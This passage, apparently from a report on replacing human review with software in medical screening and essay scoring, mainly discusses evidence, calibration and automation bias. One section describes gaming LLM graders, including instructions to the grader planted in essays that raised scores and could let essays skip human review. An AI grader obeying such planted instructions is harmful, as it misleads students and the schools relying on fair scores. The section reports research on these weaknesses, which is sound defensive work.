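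The authors call the 30% hypothetical and say that the true rate is unknown. Radiologists would have to find at least 23% of the cancers they used to miss (30 out of 129) to offset the loss. If they found 10%, about 17 more women with cancer would go home undiagnosed than under the old system. It is safe to conclude from this study only that leaving 36% unread would have missed up to 30 cancers and spared 2,444 healthy women a recall.

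The results of the two simulations also differ a great deal. Leaving 36% unread in San Francisco would have missed about 4% of the cancers that radiologists had found, while leaving half unread in Norway would have missed 0.4%. One possible reason is that the software was different. Another is that the American radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional images (tomosynthesis), while Mirai used only the flat ones. Whatever the reason, a clinic can't assume that a percentage that was safe in another study would be safe for its own patients.

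### Why a simulation is weaker evidence

Researchers have simulated screening with fewer or no human readers for years. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation that assigned women with low scores to a "no radiologist" stream. Such studies are inexpensive, can cover a million examinations, and put nobody at risk, but they combine a new rule with decisions people made under the old one.

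Radiologists who know that software has removed the easy images may read the rest differently. They might find more cancers, as Bernstein and colleagues hope, or recall more healthy women. Old readings made without the software can't show which. The MASAI trial could measure the net effect because its radiologists worked with the software.

A simulation can also set its cut-off with hindsight. Hovda and colleagues defined the lowest 70% after scoring all the images, but a clinic has to fix the cut-off before it scores the next woman's images. In MASAI, the makers had configured Transpara to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of women, but only 7.2% received one. Women near a cut-off can therefore be classified differently in practice than in a simulation.

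The old data are usually tidier than a clinic's. The Norwegian study excluded examinations without exactly four images, which the software couldn't process, and women who had been recalled for symptoms or poor images. In a live programme, staff have to handle these cases.

### Córdoba's paired trial

A Spanish study called AITIC comes closer to a real test. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the study included 31,301 women in Córdoba who had routine screening between 2022 and 2024. Transpara scored every exam. Under the new strategy, low-risk exams counted as normal without a human reader, and two radiologists with software support read each of the others.

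Every exam also went through the standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women. The new strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6%, raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. The entire gain in detection must have come from the exams that people still read, because the strategy could not detect cancer in the rest.

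This study provides better evidence than a simulation because radiologists actually read the higher-risk exams with the software. But a human read every woman's exam, so the study could not show what happens to women whose exams no human reads. The new strategy also combines two changes, software help for radiologists on higher-risk exams and no human reading of low-risk ones. A programme could make only the first change, which would still find the extra cancers and probably a few more.

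ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the new strategy missed 11 cancers and the standard one missed 54. That difference of 43 is hard to reconcile with the detection rates, since an extra 1.0 per 1,000 among 31,301 women is about 31 cancers. The new strategy clearly detected more cancers, but the company's counts make the gain look larger.

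According to the same post, leaving exams unread is an investigational use that neither the company's US clearance nor its European certificate covers. As of March 2026, Transpara was approved to help a physician reading the exam. Hospitals would also need to check each new version of the software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a later version gave 93.5% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI and AITIC, but it did no better on interval cancers.

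### Eye screening without a clinician

Some medical software gives results that no clinician has checked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels that can lead to blindness. It then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in a year.

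The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and had not previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. It excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, people who had already had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, and pregnant women. These exclusions remove many of the patients for whom a false negative would be most dangerous.

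Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported the pivotal trial in 2018. It enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics, where ordinary staff took the photographs. For the reference standard, specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, so they had better images than the software did. Of 198 people with more than mild disease, the software missed 25, or about 13%. It correctly cleared about 90% of the people without that level of disease.

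Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative to the software is often no test at all. A 13% miss rate is therefore less alarming than it would be if the software had replaced an eye specialist. Retinopathy also tends to progress slowly, so a case missed one year may still be caught the next. Neither argument applies to mammograms that two radiologists would otherwise have read.

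Unreadable photographs can cancel much of the benefit of automated screening. The software in the American trial produced a result for 96% of participants. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a different system, made by Google, in clinics in Thailand, where it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. The clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist, including some whose eyes were probably fine. This was safe, but it meant that patients had to travel and miss work for visits the software was supposed to spare them.

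### Normal chest X-rays and harmless moles

ChestLink, a chest X-ray system made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained a European CE mark in 2022 for reporting normal images without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it has high confidence that an image shows nothing abnormal, and a radiologist reads everything else. It is one of the closest medical parallels to the proposal to skip human review when a system's confidence is high.

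Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested automated reading on existing chest X-rays from 1,529 adults at four Danish hospitals. They used only standard front-view images, which excluded many taken at the bedside. Three chest radiologists read the images to set the reference standard, so the study measured agreement with experts and did not follow patients to see whether disease appeared later.

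The software missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal images, including one with a critical finding. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, compared with 72% for the hospitals' original reports. But it would have reported only 130 images by itself, and those included the 10 it missed, so about 8% of the reports released without human review would have been wrong.

Both figures are correct. In these hospitals, 72% of the images were abnormal, whereas in breast screening nearly every released image is normal whatever the software does. Radiologists would have had only 8.5% fewer reports to write. The system might still be worth using, because most of the abnormalities it missed were not critical and the original reports missed many more.

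Britain's National Health Service has used DERM, software from the company Skin Analytics, to assess moles and other skin lesions in adults urgently referred by their doctors for suspected cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens. Unsuitable lesions, such as those under a nail or hidden by hair, go to a dermatologist. In some hospitals, patients whose lesions the software classes as benign can leave without a dermatologist's review.

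In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments and devices, supported DERM's use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on Black and brown skin. Missed cancers will be difficult to count. Doctors usually biopsy suspicious lesions but not those the software clears, so a missed melanoma may become known only if the patient comes back. A low number of reported misses could mean that the software is very good or that nobody followed the released patients for long enough.

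### Letting past errors decide who reads

All the systems above use a cut-off on the software's own score. The Norwegian study's software uses two, one for clearly normal images and one for clearly suspicious ones, and leaves the rest for radiologists. Vara (2026) calls this "decision referral". Hovda and colleagues say the software is not confident enough about the cases in between, but the cut-offs are still limits on how suspicious an image looks. With the loosest settings, the two scores conflicted for 25 cancers, which counted as both normal and suspicious.

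A learned deferral rule also takes the clinicians' record into account. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) built one called CoDoC. It uses the software's score, the clinician's decision and the eventual diagnosis from past cases to learn at which scores the software has been more reliable than clinicians. It accepts the software's answer at those scores and defers to the clinician at all others. Unlike a plain confidence threshold, the rule can accept the software's answer at a score where the software is mediocre if clinicians are worse.

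In another simulation, using old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than standard double reading, with the same number of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. Its rule depends on how well the clinicians in the past data performed, so a hospital with better or worse radiologists would need a rule learned from its own data.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested conformal prediction with software that detects prostate cancer in tissue samples on microscope slides. Without conformal prediction, the software made 14 errors in detecting cancer among 794 samples. With it, the software gave an answer only when the conformal set contained exactly one, and left 175 samples (22%) for a pathologist. It made one error among the 619 samples it answered.

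This is good evidence that conformal sets can pick out a model's mistakes when new samples resemble the old ones. The study also tested unusual types of prostate tissue, on which the software alone was wrong about a quarter of the time. The method correctly held back 80% of those samples. Three of the roughly 36 answers it released were wrong, an error rate of about 8%.

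## Confident scores that are wrong

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) argue that releasing only the sets with a single answer, on the grounds that those answers are reliable, is a misuse of conformal prediction. Olsson and colleagues did this with prostate samples. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested images of skin conditions, single-answer sets were right more often than the target required. They attribute this to the model's ordinary confidence, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average across all sets.

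A score can be confident and wrong because the cases have changed since calibration, because the software is accurate on average but not for a particular group, because the reference scores are biased, or because people have learned what the software scores highly. Sending the least confident cases to a person catches few of these errors.

### A different X-ray machine

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of X-ray machine. The software scored each image from 0 to 100, and the best single cut-off for separating women with cancer from the rest was 23. Sensitivity in the table covers cancers found at screening or within the next year.

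| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at a cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at that cut-off | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Sensitivity with a separate cut-off for each machine | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Radiologists had found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 mammograms on the Philips machine, compared with 5.3 on the Siemens and 3.9 on the GE, so the low scores on the Philips images did not mean that those women were healthier. An executive at iCAD, which makes the software, said that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the low scores.

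Giving the Philips machine its own cut-off of 16 helped only partly, and the 77.1% is probably optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same images they tested them on. Both sensitivity figures for the Philips machine are also rough because they are based on only 35 cancers.

A confidence rule would probably not have sent these images to a radiologist, because a score of 3 out of 100 looks like a confident negative. A random audit would have been slow to reveal the problem. At the cut-off of 23, the software missed 12 of the cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine, and a 10% audit would have contained about one of them. Two simple checks would have worked much better. The clinic could have held back images from any machine on which the software was untested, or compared the share of images flagged on each machine, which requires no diagnoses.

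Britain's National Health Service (NHS) used a similar comparison when it tried Google's mammography software at 12 sites without letting the results affect patients' care. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues had used images from 2016 to set the software's cut-off for recalling women (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). On new images from 2023, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team changed the cut-off, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

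The software still ranked images as well as before, so the main problem was the cut-off. This error was easy to notice because it produced too many recalls. A shift in the other direction would have reduced recalls, which might have looked like an improvement until the missed cancers appeared.

For an essay scorer, the closest equivalent of a new machine is a new essay question. Karim and colleagues warn that a change of topic or candidates could weaken their coverage guarantee, but a change of topic doesn't always do harm. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained a language model on 480 essays about two questions and tested it on 12,100 essays about eight others. The model chose the right one of three bands for 76.8% to 80.5% of essays, depending on the question. These figures measure accuracy, and Gayed did not test intervals.

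### Recalibrating after a change

Some conformal methods are designed to keep coverage at its target level when the cases change. Weighted conformal prediction does this by giving some calibration cases more weight than others.

Suppose a school has 100 calibration essays, 20 of them by students still learning English. Intervals of ±0.9 miss the raters' score on 6 of those 20 essays and 4 of the other 80, so overall coverage is 90%. The next year, half the students are English learners, and the miss rate rises to 17.5%, the average of 30% for English learners and 5% for everyone else.

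To match the new mix, the method counts each learner's essay 2.5 times and each other essay 0.625 times. Counted this way, the old essays show that ±0.9 now covers only 82.5%, so the method widens the intervals until weighted coverage is back to 90%. In general, the weight of a case x is

w(x) = (how common cases like x are now) / (how common they were in the calibration set)

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that weighting the calibration cases restores coverage if the weights are correct and only the mix of cases has changed. If raters start marking the same essays more harshly, no weighting will fix the intervals. Weighting also can't help with a kind of case missing from the calibration set, such as Philips mammograms when the set contains only Siemens ones. When nobody can describe the change exactly,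 a theorem gives an upper limit on the lost coverage, but that limit depends on how different the old and new cases are, which somebody still has to estimate.

In practice, people have to estimate the weights too. *COMPASS* (2025), which puts intervals around measurements from medical images, trains a classifier to tell new images from calibration images. If p is the classifier's probability that a calibration image is new, the usual formula for its weight is p/(1 − p), so an image at 80% gets four times the weight of one at 50%. This requires a batch of new images, but they don't need labels.

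Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no description of the change. It adjusts the permitted miss rate after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ sets the size of each adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the latest interval missed the reference score and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.001. The adjustments balance when one interval in ten misses.

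The method therefore needs the right answer soon after each case. A school that skips human review of an essay never gets a reference score for it, and a screening programme may not learn of an interval cancer for two years. The method also controls only the average over time, so wide prediction intervals in one month can offset a run of bad ones the month before.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, reports coverage between 84% and 99.9% on validation data but between 12% and 100% on later data. The adaptive method restored average coverage after a severe shift, but its prediction sets became much less informative. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, including those where coverage stayed high. So a check for unusual inputs can detect that cases have changed, but not whether the change lowers coverage.

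Labelling new cases is the more dependable remedy. Mehrtens and colleagues trained software on images from three clinics to find tumour tissue, and its prediction sets fell short of their coverage target on images from two other clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage. They also warn that coverage can fail when a disease becomes more or less common, even if the images look the same. A hospital that knows the new rate from its records can reweight the calibration cases to match.

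### A good average and a badly served group

Coverage can also be poor for some people even when nothing has changed. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, and 90% of cases have 92% coverage while the other 10% have 72%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, which meets the target, but the miss rate is 28% in the smaller group and 8% in the larger one, or three and a half times as high.

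In Mehrtens and colleagues' test on seven skin conditions, overall coverage met its target, but only coverage for ordinary moles exceeded it. Coverage was too low for melanoma, the most dangerous condition a clinic would look for.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found a similar pattern in forecasts of brain and memory measurements for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so for only 82.5% of visits by patients with the most severe symptoms, though that group had just 40 visits. Across two sets of patients, coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points in groups with high genetic risk or severe disease. The average shortfall was zero for groups defined by age, sex, education or race, although coverage for people aged 80 or over was about five points too low. A fairness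 check limited to race and sex would therefore have missed most of the problem.

The obvious fix is to calibrate each group separately. A 90% interval then requires at least nine labelled cases per group, but nine is far too few for a stable result. Coverage varies around 90% from one calibration sample to another, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for 9 cases, 3 for 99 and 1 for 999. An exam with eight questions, taken by speakers of 11 first languages, would have 88 groups, so people would have to mark more than 8,700 essays to provide 99 for each group.

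Separate calibration can make coverage worse when there are too few cases. In Zhong and colleagues' study, it lowered coverage for the most severely ill patients from 82.5% to 77.5%. Pooling the held-out errors from several rounds of testing gave each group more cases and raised coverage to 90%, but made the intervals about twice as wide as the standard ones. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), standard coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across 12 groups defined by race and education, and separate calibration widened that range. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that methods aimed at smaller groups of hospital patients often produce larger prediction sets. If a school or hospital reviews cases with wide intervals, a fairer method may send many more cases from those groups to review.

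Sensitivity is measured only on people who have the disease, so when a disease is rare, even a large group may include too few cases to measure it well. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but they could not rule out a meaningful loss of sensitivity for women of mixed ethnicity. Of the 1,132 such women in the study, probably only about 20 had cancer.

Routing by confidence does not help with this problem, because the intervals are too narrow for the people who need wider ones. A check for unusual inputs might catch some of these cases, but it may not flag a melanoma as unusual. A random audit would help if somebody broke down the results by group. In the example with 72% coverage, an audit of 200 cases would include about 20 from the smaller group, and five or six of those would be misses, where two would be expected.

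### When the reference scores are biased

Group-wise calibration still relies on the human scores being correct. Suppose raters mark essays in a certain dialect a point too low and the engine learns to do the same. An essay that deserves a 4 might get a 3, with an interval from 2.7 to 3.3. Such intervals could contain the raters' scores 90% of the time, even within the dialect group, but almost never contain the score an essay deserved.

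*Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Wilson and Huang, who found in 2024 that a system for scoring writing added no bias of its own against English learners but reproduced the bias in the human scores.

Guo and colleagues' own study, of California's eighth-grade science test, looks more reassuring. They measured the gap between the average scores of English learners and other students under both human and software scoring. The two gaps did not differ significantly on questions with about 30,000 or 1,000 answers from English learners. On questions with only about 200, training the software on equal numbers of answers from each group reduced the typical gap from 0.49 points to 0.37.

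The study counts that smaller gap as a distortion because it treats the human gap as correct. A scorer that copied the raters' bias perfectly would therefore pass. The result for 1,000 answers is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers only five questions. With five questions, the study's statistical test for the gaps can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have found a significant difference.

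In Gayed's study, trained raters had placed each of the 12,100 essays in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model scored writers from European-language backgrounds 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than writers from East Asian-language backgrounds. Of the essays that raters had placed in the high band, the model also placed 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

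This may or may not be bias, because the public data contain only the three bands, and the German speakers' essays could have been nearer the top of each one. Gayed ruled out a simpler explanation, that the model gave higher scores to language groups with more essays in its training data. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of training essays (56 and 52), but the model scored the Korean speakers' essays below average for their band and the Spanish speakers' slightly above. The raters' original half-point scores could show whether the essays differed in quality, provided the raters were fair.

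A model may also infer a writer's background from the essay alone. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that when a model correctly guessed a writer's first-language background, its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrong, the pattern reversed. This suggests that the inferred background may affect the score, but essays that reveal a writer's background may also be harder to score for other reasons.

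In medicine, the records used as labels can miss disease. Kelly and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up on 115,973 women. The initial screening found 876 cancers, and another 1,125 were found before or at the next one. The software's sensitivity was 91.3% for the cancers found at the initial screening and 54.1% for all the cancers. It had flagged about a quarter of the later cancers, or roughly 280 women. A hospital that calibrated on the initial screening results would have counted those flags as false alarms. Some of the later cancers were probably new, so the software could not have found them all.

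The usual checks are unlikely to expose biased labels. The software can report high confidence, the cases can look ordinary, and an audit by the same raters or radiologists would repeat the original mistake. For essays, the best test is probably to have people who know the dialect score a sample without seeing the earlier marks. In medicine, following patients for longer serves the same purpose, although it takes years.

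### Writing for the scorer

The essays used to calibrate a scoring engine usually come from students who had little reason to tailor their writing to software. Once a machine score counts, some students will try to work out what raises it.

In a 2001 study at ETS, Powers and colleagues invited experts to write essays that its e-rater engine would score wrongly. One expert wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and got the top score. LLM judges have similarly favoured longer answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) padded chatbot answers with a reworded copy of a list that each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the padded answer higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These are old models, and the large gap between them is a reason to test each new judge instead of assuming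 that it shares the fault.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models rewarded fluent writing over deeper reasoning. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), researchers replaced students' answers with fixed phrases such as "Solution" or "I don't know". The model sometimes gave credit anyway, apparently because it filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer in its prompt. It also occasionally gave partial credit to text that merely claimed to be good.

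The most direct way to inflate an automated score is to write an instruction to the grader in the essay. Karjus and colleagues tried this with Estonian trial exams marked out of 27. When the grading prompt had no protection against such instructions, the added text raised scores by an average of 6.43 points, almost a quarter of the scale. This result doesn't measure how much of the increase a better prompt would prevent.

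Such text could also defeat a system that uses interval width to decide which essays a human reads. In Sheng and colleagues' method, an instruction that pushed nearly all the judge's probability onto a 5 might raise the score and narrow the interval, so the essay would skip human review.

The defences that have been tested have had mixed results. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 23% when it was asked for shorter answers to 64% when it was asked for longer ones. A statistical correction for length narrowed that range to between 42% and 52%. But the correction is designed for averages over hundreds of answers, so it is better suited to ranking chatbots than to finding a student who padded an essay. Longer essays are also often better, so a scorer that ignored length completely could be unfair to students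 who had more to say.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested models under pressure from misleading text and found that weighted calibration did not help. An attacker can change the text after seeing the correction, so there is no fixed new population to weight the calibration data towards.

Checks for unusual inputs work well against crude tricks. The Texas check for answers full of unfamiliar words flagged answers that human graders nearly always gave a zero. Software can also look for repeated paragraphs or for sentences addressed to a grader, although students who learn about a check can avoid triggering it. A random audit can find tricks that nobody thought to check for, as long as the reader sees exactly what the software received. A person reading a printout would miss an instruction typed in white on a white page.

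## What human review corrects, and when the law requires it

Human review helps only when the reviewer corrects a result the software got wrong. Reviewers also change correct results to wrong ones, and if they do this more often than they fix errors, review leaves more wrong results than before.

### The error rate after review

Suppose software is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct results. (In the cost rule earlier, c was the cost of a review and s the share of errors it corrected.) The error rate after review is

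e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. The reviewer in this table corrects 60% of errors and makes 2% of correct results wrong.

| Error rate before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
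| 20% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 9.6% |

At 2%, this reviewer makes things worse, because there are 49 correct results to spoil for every wrong one to fix. Review lowers the error rate only when

e > s/(c + s)

which is about 3.2% here.

This is a good argument for sending only the doubtful essays to a reviewer. Suppose an engine scores 1,000 essays, 800 of them with high confidence. It gets 2% of those 800 wrong and 20% of the other 200, which makes 56 errors. If the reviewer reads every essay, about 41 errors remain. If the reviewer reads only the 200 doubtful ones, which is a fifth of the work, about 35 remain.

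The argument depends on s, the share of correct scores that the reviewer spoils. If a more careful reviewer spoiled only 0.2% of them, full review would be better, leaving 24 errors compared with 32 if the reviewer read only the doubtful essays. Measuring s is difficult because someone has to know which scores were correct before the reviewer changed them.

The formula can also show that routing would not reduce errors. Values of c and s measured on ordinary cases may not hold for doubtful ones. In Texas, human readers also agreed with each other less on the low-confidence answers. If c falls to 40% and s rises to 10% on the 200 doubtful essays, the error rate after review is still 20%, even though the school has paid for 200 readings.

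A simple count of errors also gives every mistake the same weight. In the earlier clinic example, a radiologist reading the unflagged mammograms finds 16 of the 20 cancers but recalls 3% of the healthy women. This raises the number of errors from 20 to 286, yet the reading is still worthwhile. A hospital should therefore weight the two parts of the formula by how much harm each kind of mistake does.

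### People who follow wrong suggestions

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better, lowers c. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product had made the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

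The last column below applies the formula to these figures, with suggestions that are wrong 30% of the time, as in those 40 cases.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Accepting every suggestion would have given an error rate of 30%. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. Part of the reason is that all three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions.

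These numbers don't carry over directly to a clinic. Choosing a neighbouring category counts as an error here but may not change the patient's care. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The 30% error rate is also high, and radiologists who see a wrong suggestion only once a month might trust the software even more, or the error might stand out more to them.

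Language models have a similar effect on physicians. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For a randomly assigned group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. If accuracy was unchanged on the three cases without errors in the advice, it fell by about 23 points on the other three. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, so such training doesn't solve the problem.

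Other common remedies have also disappointed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for a machine's output doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Warnings may not help much either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

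People can also trust software too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of that gap may come from how the physicians phrased their questions, but many evidently had access to a better answer and didn't use it. A reviewer with the same habits would have a high s.

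Most of this evidence comes from experiments with invented errors or written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two apart, which the researchers take as evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. But this comparison can't show whether the physicians would have caught a wrong assessment, because that depends on what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

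### Reading before or after seeing the score

Hiding the machine's result is the obvious way to prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows how much that could matter. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without AI marks. The table covers scans on which the AI had marked something harmless, with 30 readings per group in each condition.

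| Readers | Called the scan unremarkable without AI | With the false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Inexperienced readers who saw the mark contradicted the false alarm less than a quarter of the time, while those who didn't see it would have contradicted it nearly two-thirds of the time. The very experienced readers showed no change, but with so few readings this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the mammogram experiment suggests that they aren't.

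Blind review can increase errors. If the reviewer's result replaces the software's, as it does in Texas, the final error rate is the reviewer's, however accurate the software was. Suppose an engine gives the wrong pass or fail result for 10% of essays, and a reader who hasn't seen its result is wrong on 15%. Using the reader's results instead raises the error rate from 10% to 15%.

A school can avoid this by keeping both results and sending disagreements to a third reader. If their errors are unrelated, the engine and the first reader are both wrong on 1.5% of essays, and nobody notices. They disagree on another 22%. If the third reader is also wrong 15% of the time, settling those disagreements leaves errors on 3.3% of all essays, for a final error rate of 4.8%. The informed reviewer in the first table would reduce the engine's 10% error rate to 5.8% without any third readings. The advantage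 of blind reading is probably smaller in practice, since readers and software tend to struggle with the same essays.

A compromise is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, then let them revise it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they deferred less but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

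Reviewers should always do random audits without seeing the software's score, because a reader who has seen the score tends to agree with it, which makes the software look more accurate than it is.

### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Routing also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. If radiologists had left 70% of the Norwegian mammograms unread, about 1 in 43 of the remaining examinations would have been from women with cancer, compared with about 1 in 130 overall. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that such a change may subconsciously shift a radiologist's operating point, the balance between missing cancers and recalling healthy women.

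The shift could help detection. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed 30% of cancers when the images were mixed into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half of the images showed cancer. This lends some support to the American simulation that assumed radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they used to miss. But in that simulation, leaving 36% of mammograms unread would have raised the share with cancer among the rest by only about half, far less than in the experiment. Greater alertness also usually leads to more false alarms.

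The same effect works against radiologists who read images that the software scores as low-risk. They expect to find nothing, and if they can also see the low score, automation bias makes them even more likely to judge the image normal. In MASAI, most mammograms had a single reader, who worked under these conditions. The trial's overall results were good, but they don't show how well radiologists did on the low-scoring images.

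There seems to be no comparable experiment for essays. Markers learn what a 4 looks like partly by reading many ordinary 4s, so someone who reads only strange or borderline essays could drift from the standard. People may also rely on software most in hard cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions an assistant for pathologists that improved their performance overall but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

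A simple precaution is to mix ordinary cases into the queue without labelling them. Texas does something like this when it sends a random tenth of its answers to human scorers. If some of the added cases already have well-established scores, reviewers' changes to them can also be used to estimate s.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who does well in a trial may do worse after years of using the software. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

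In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

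The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could have caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The endoscopists were also busier in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over more than 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software's marks, and that habit could fade once they stopped using it.

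A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With software | After |
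|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same before and after they had used it. But these doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they were on average 17 months further into the study, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

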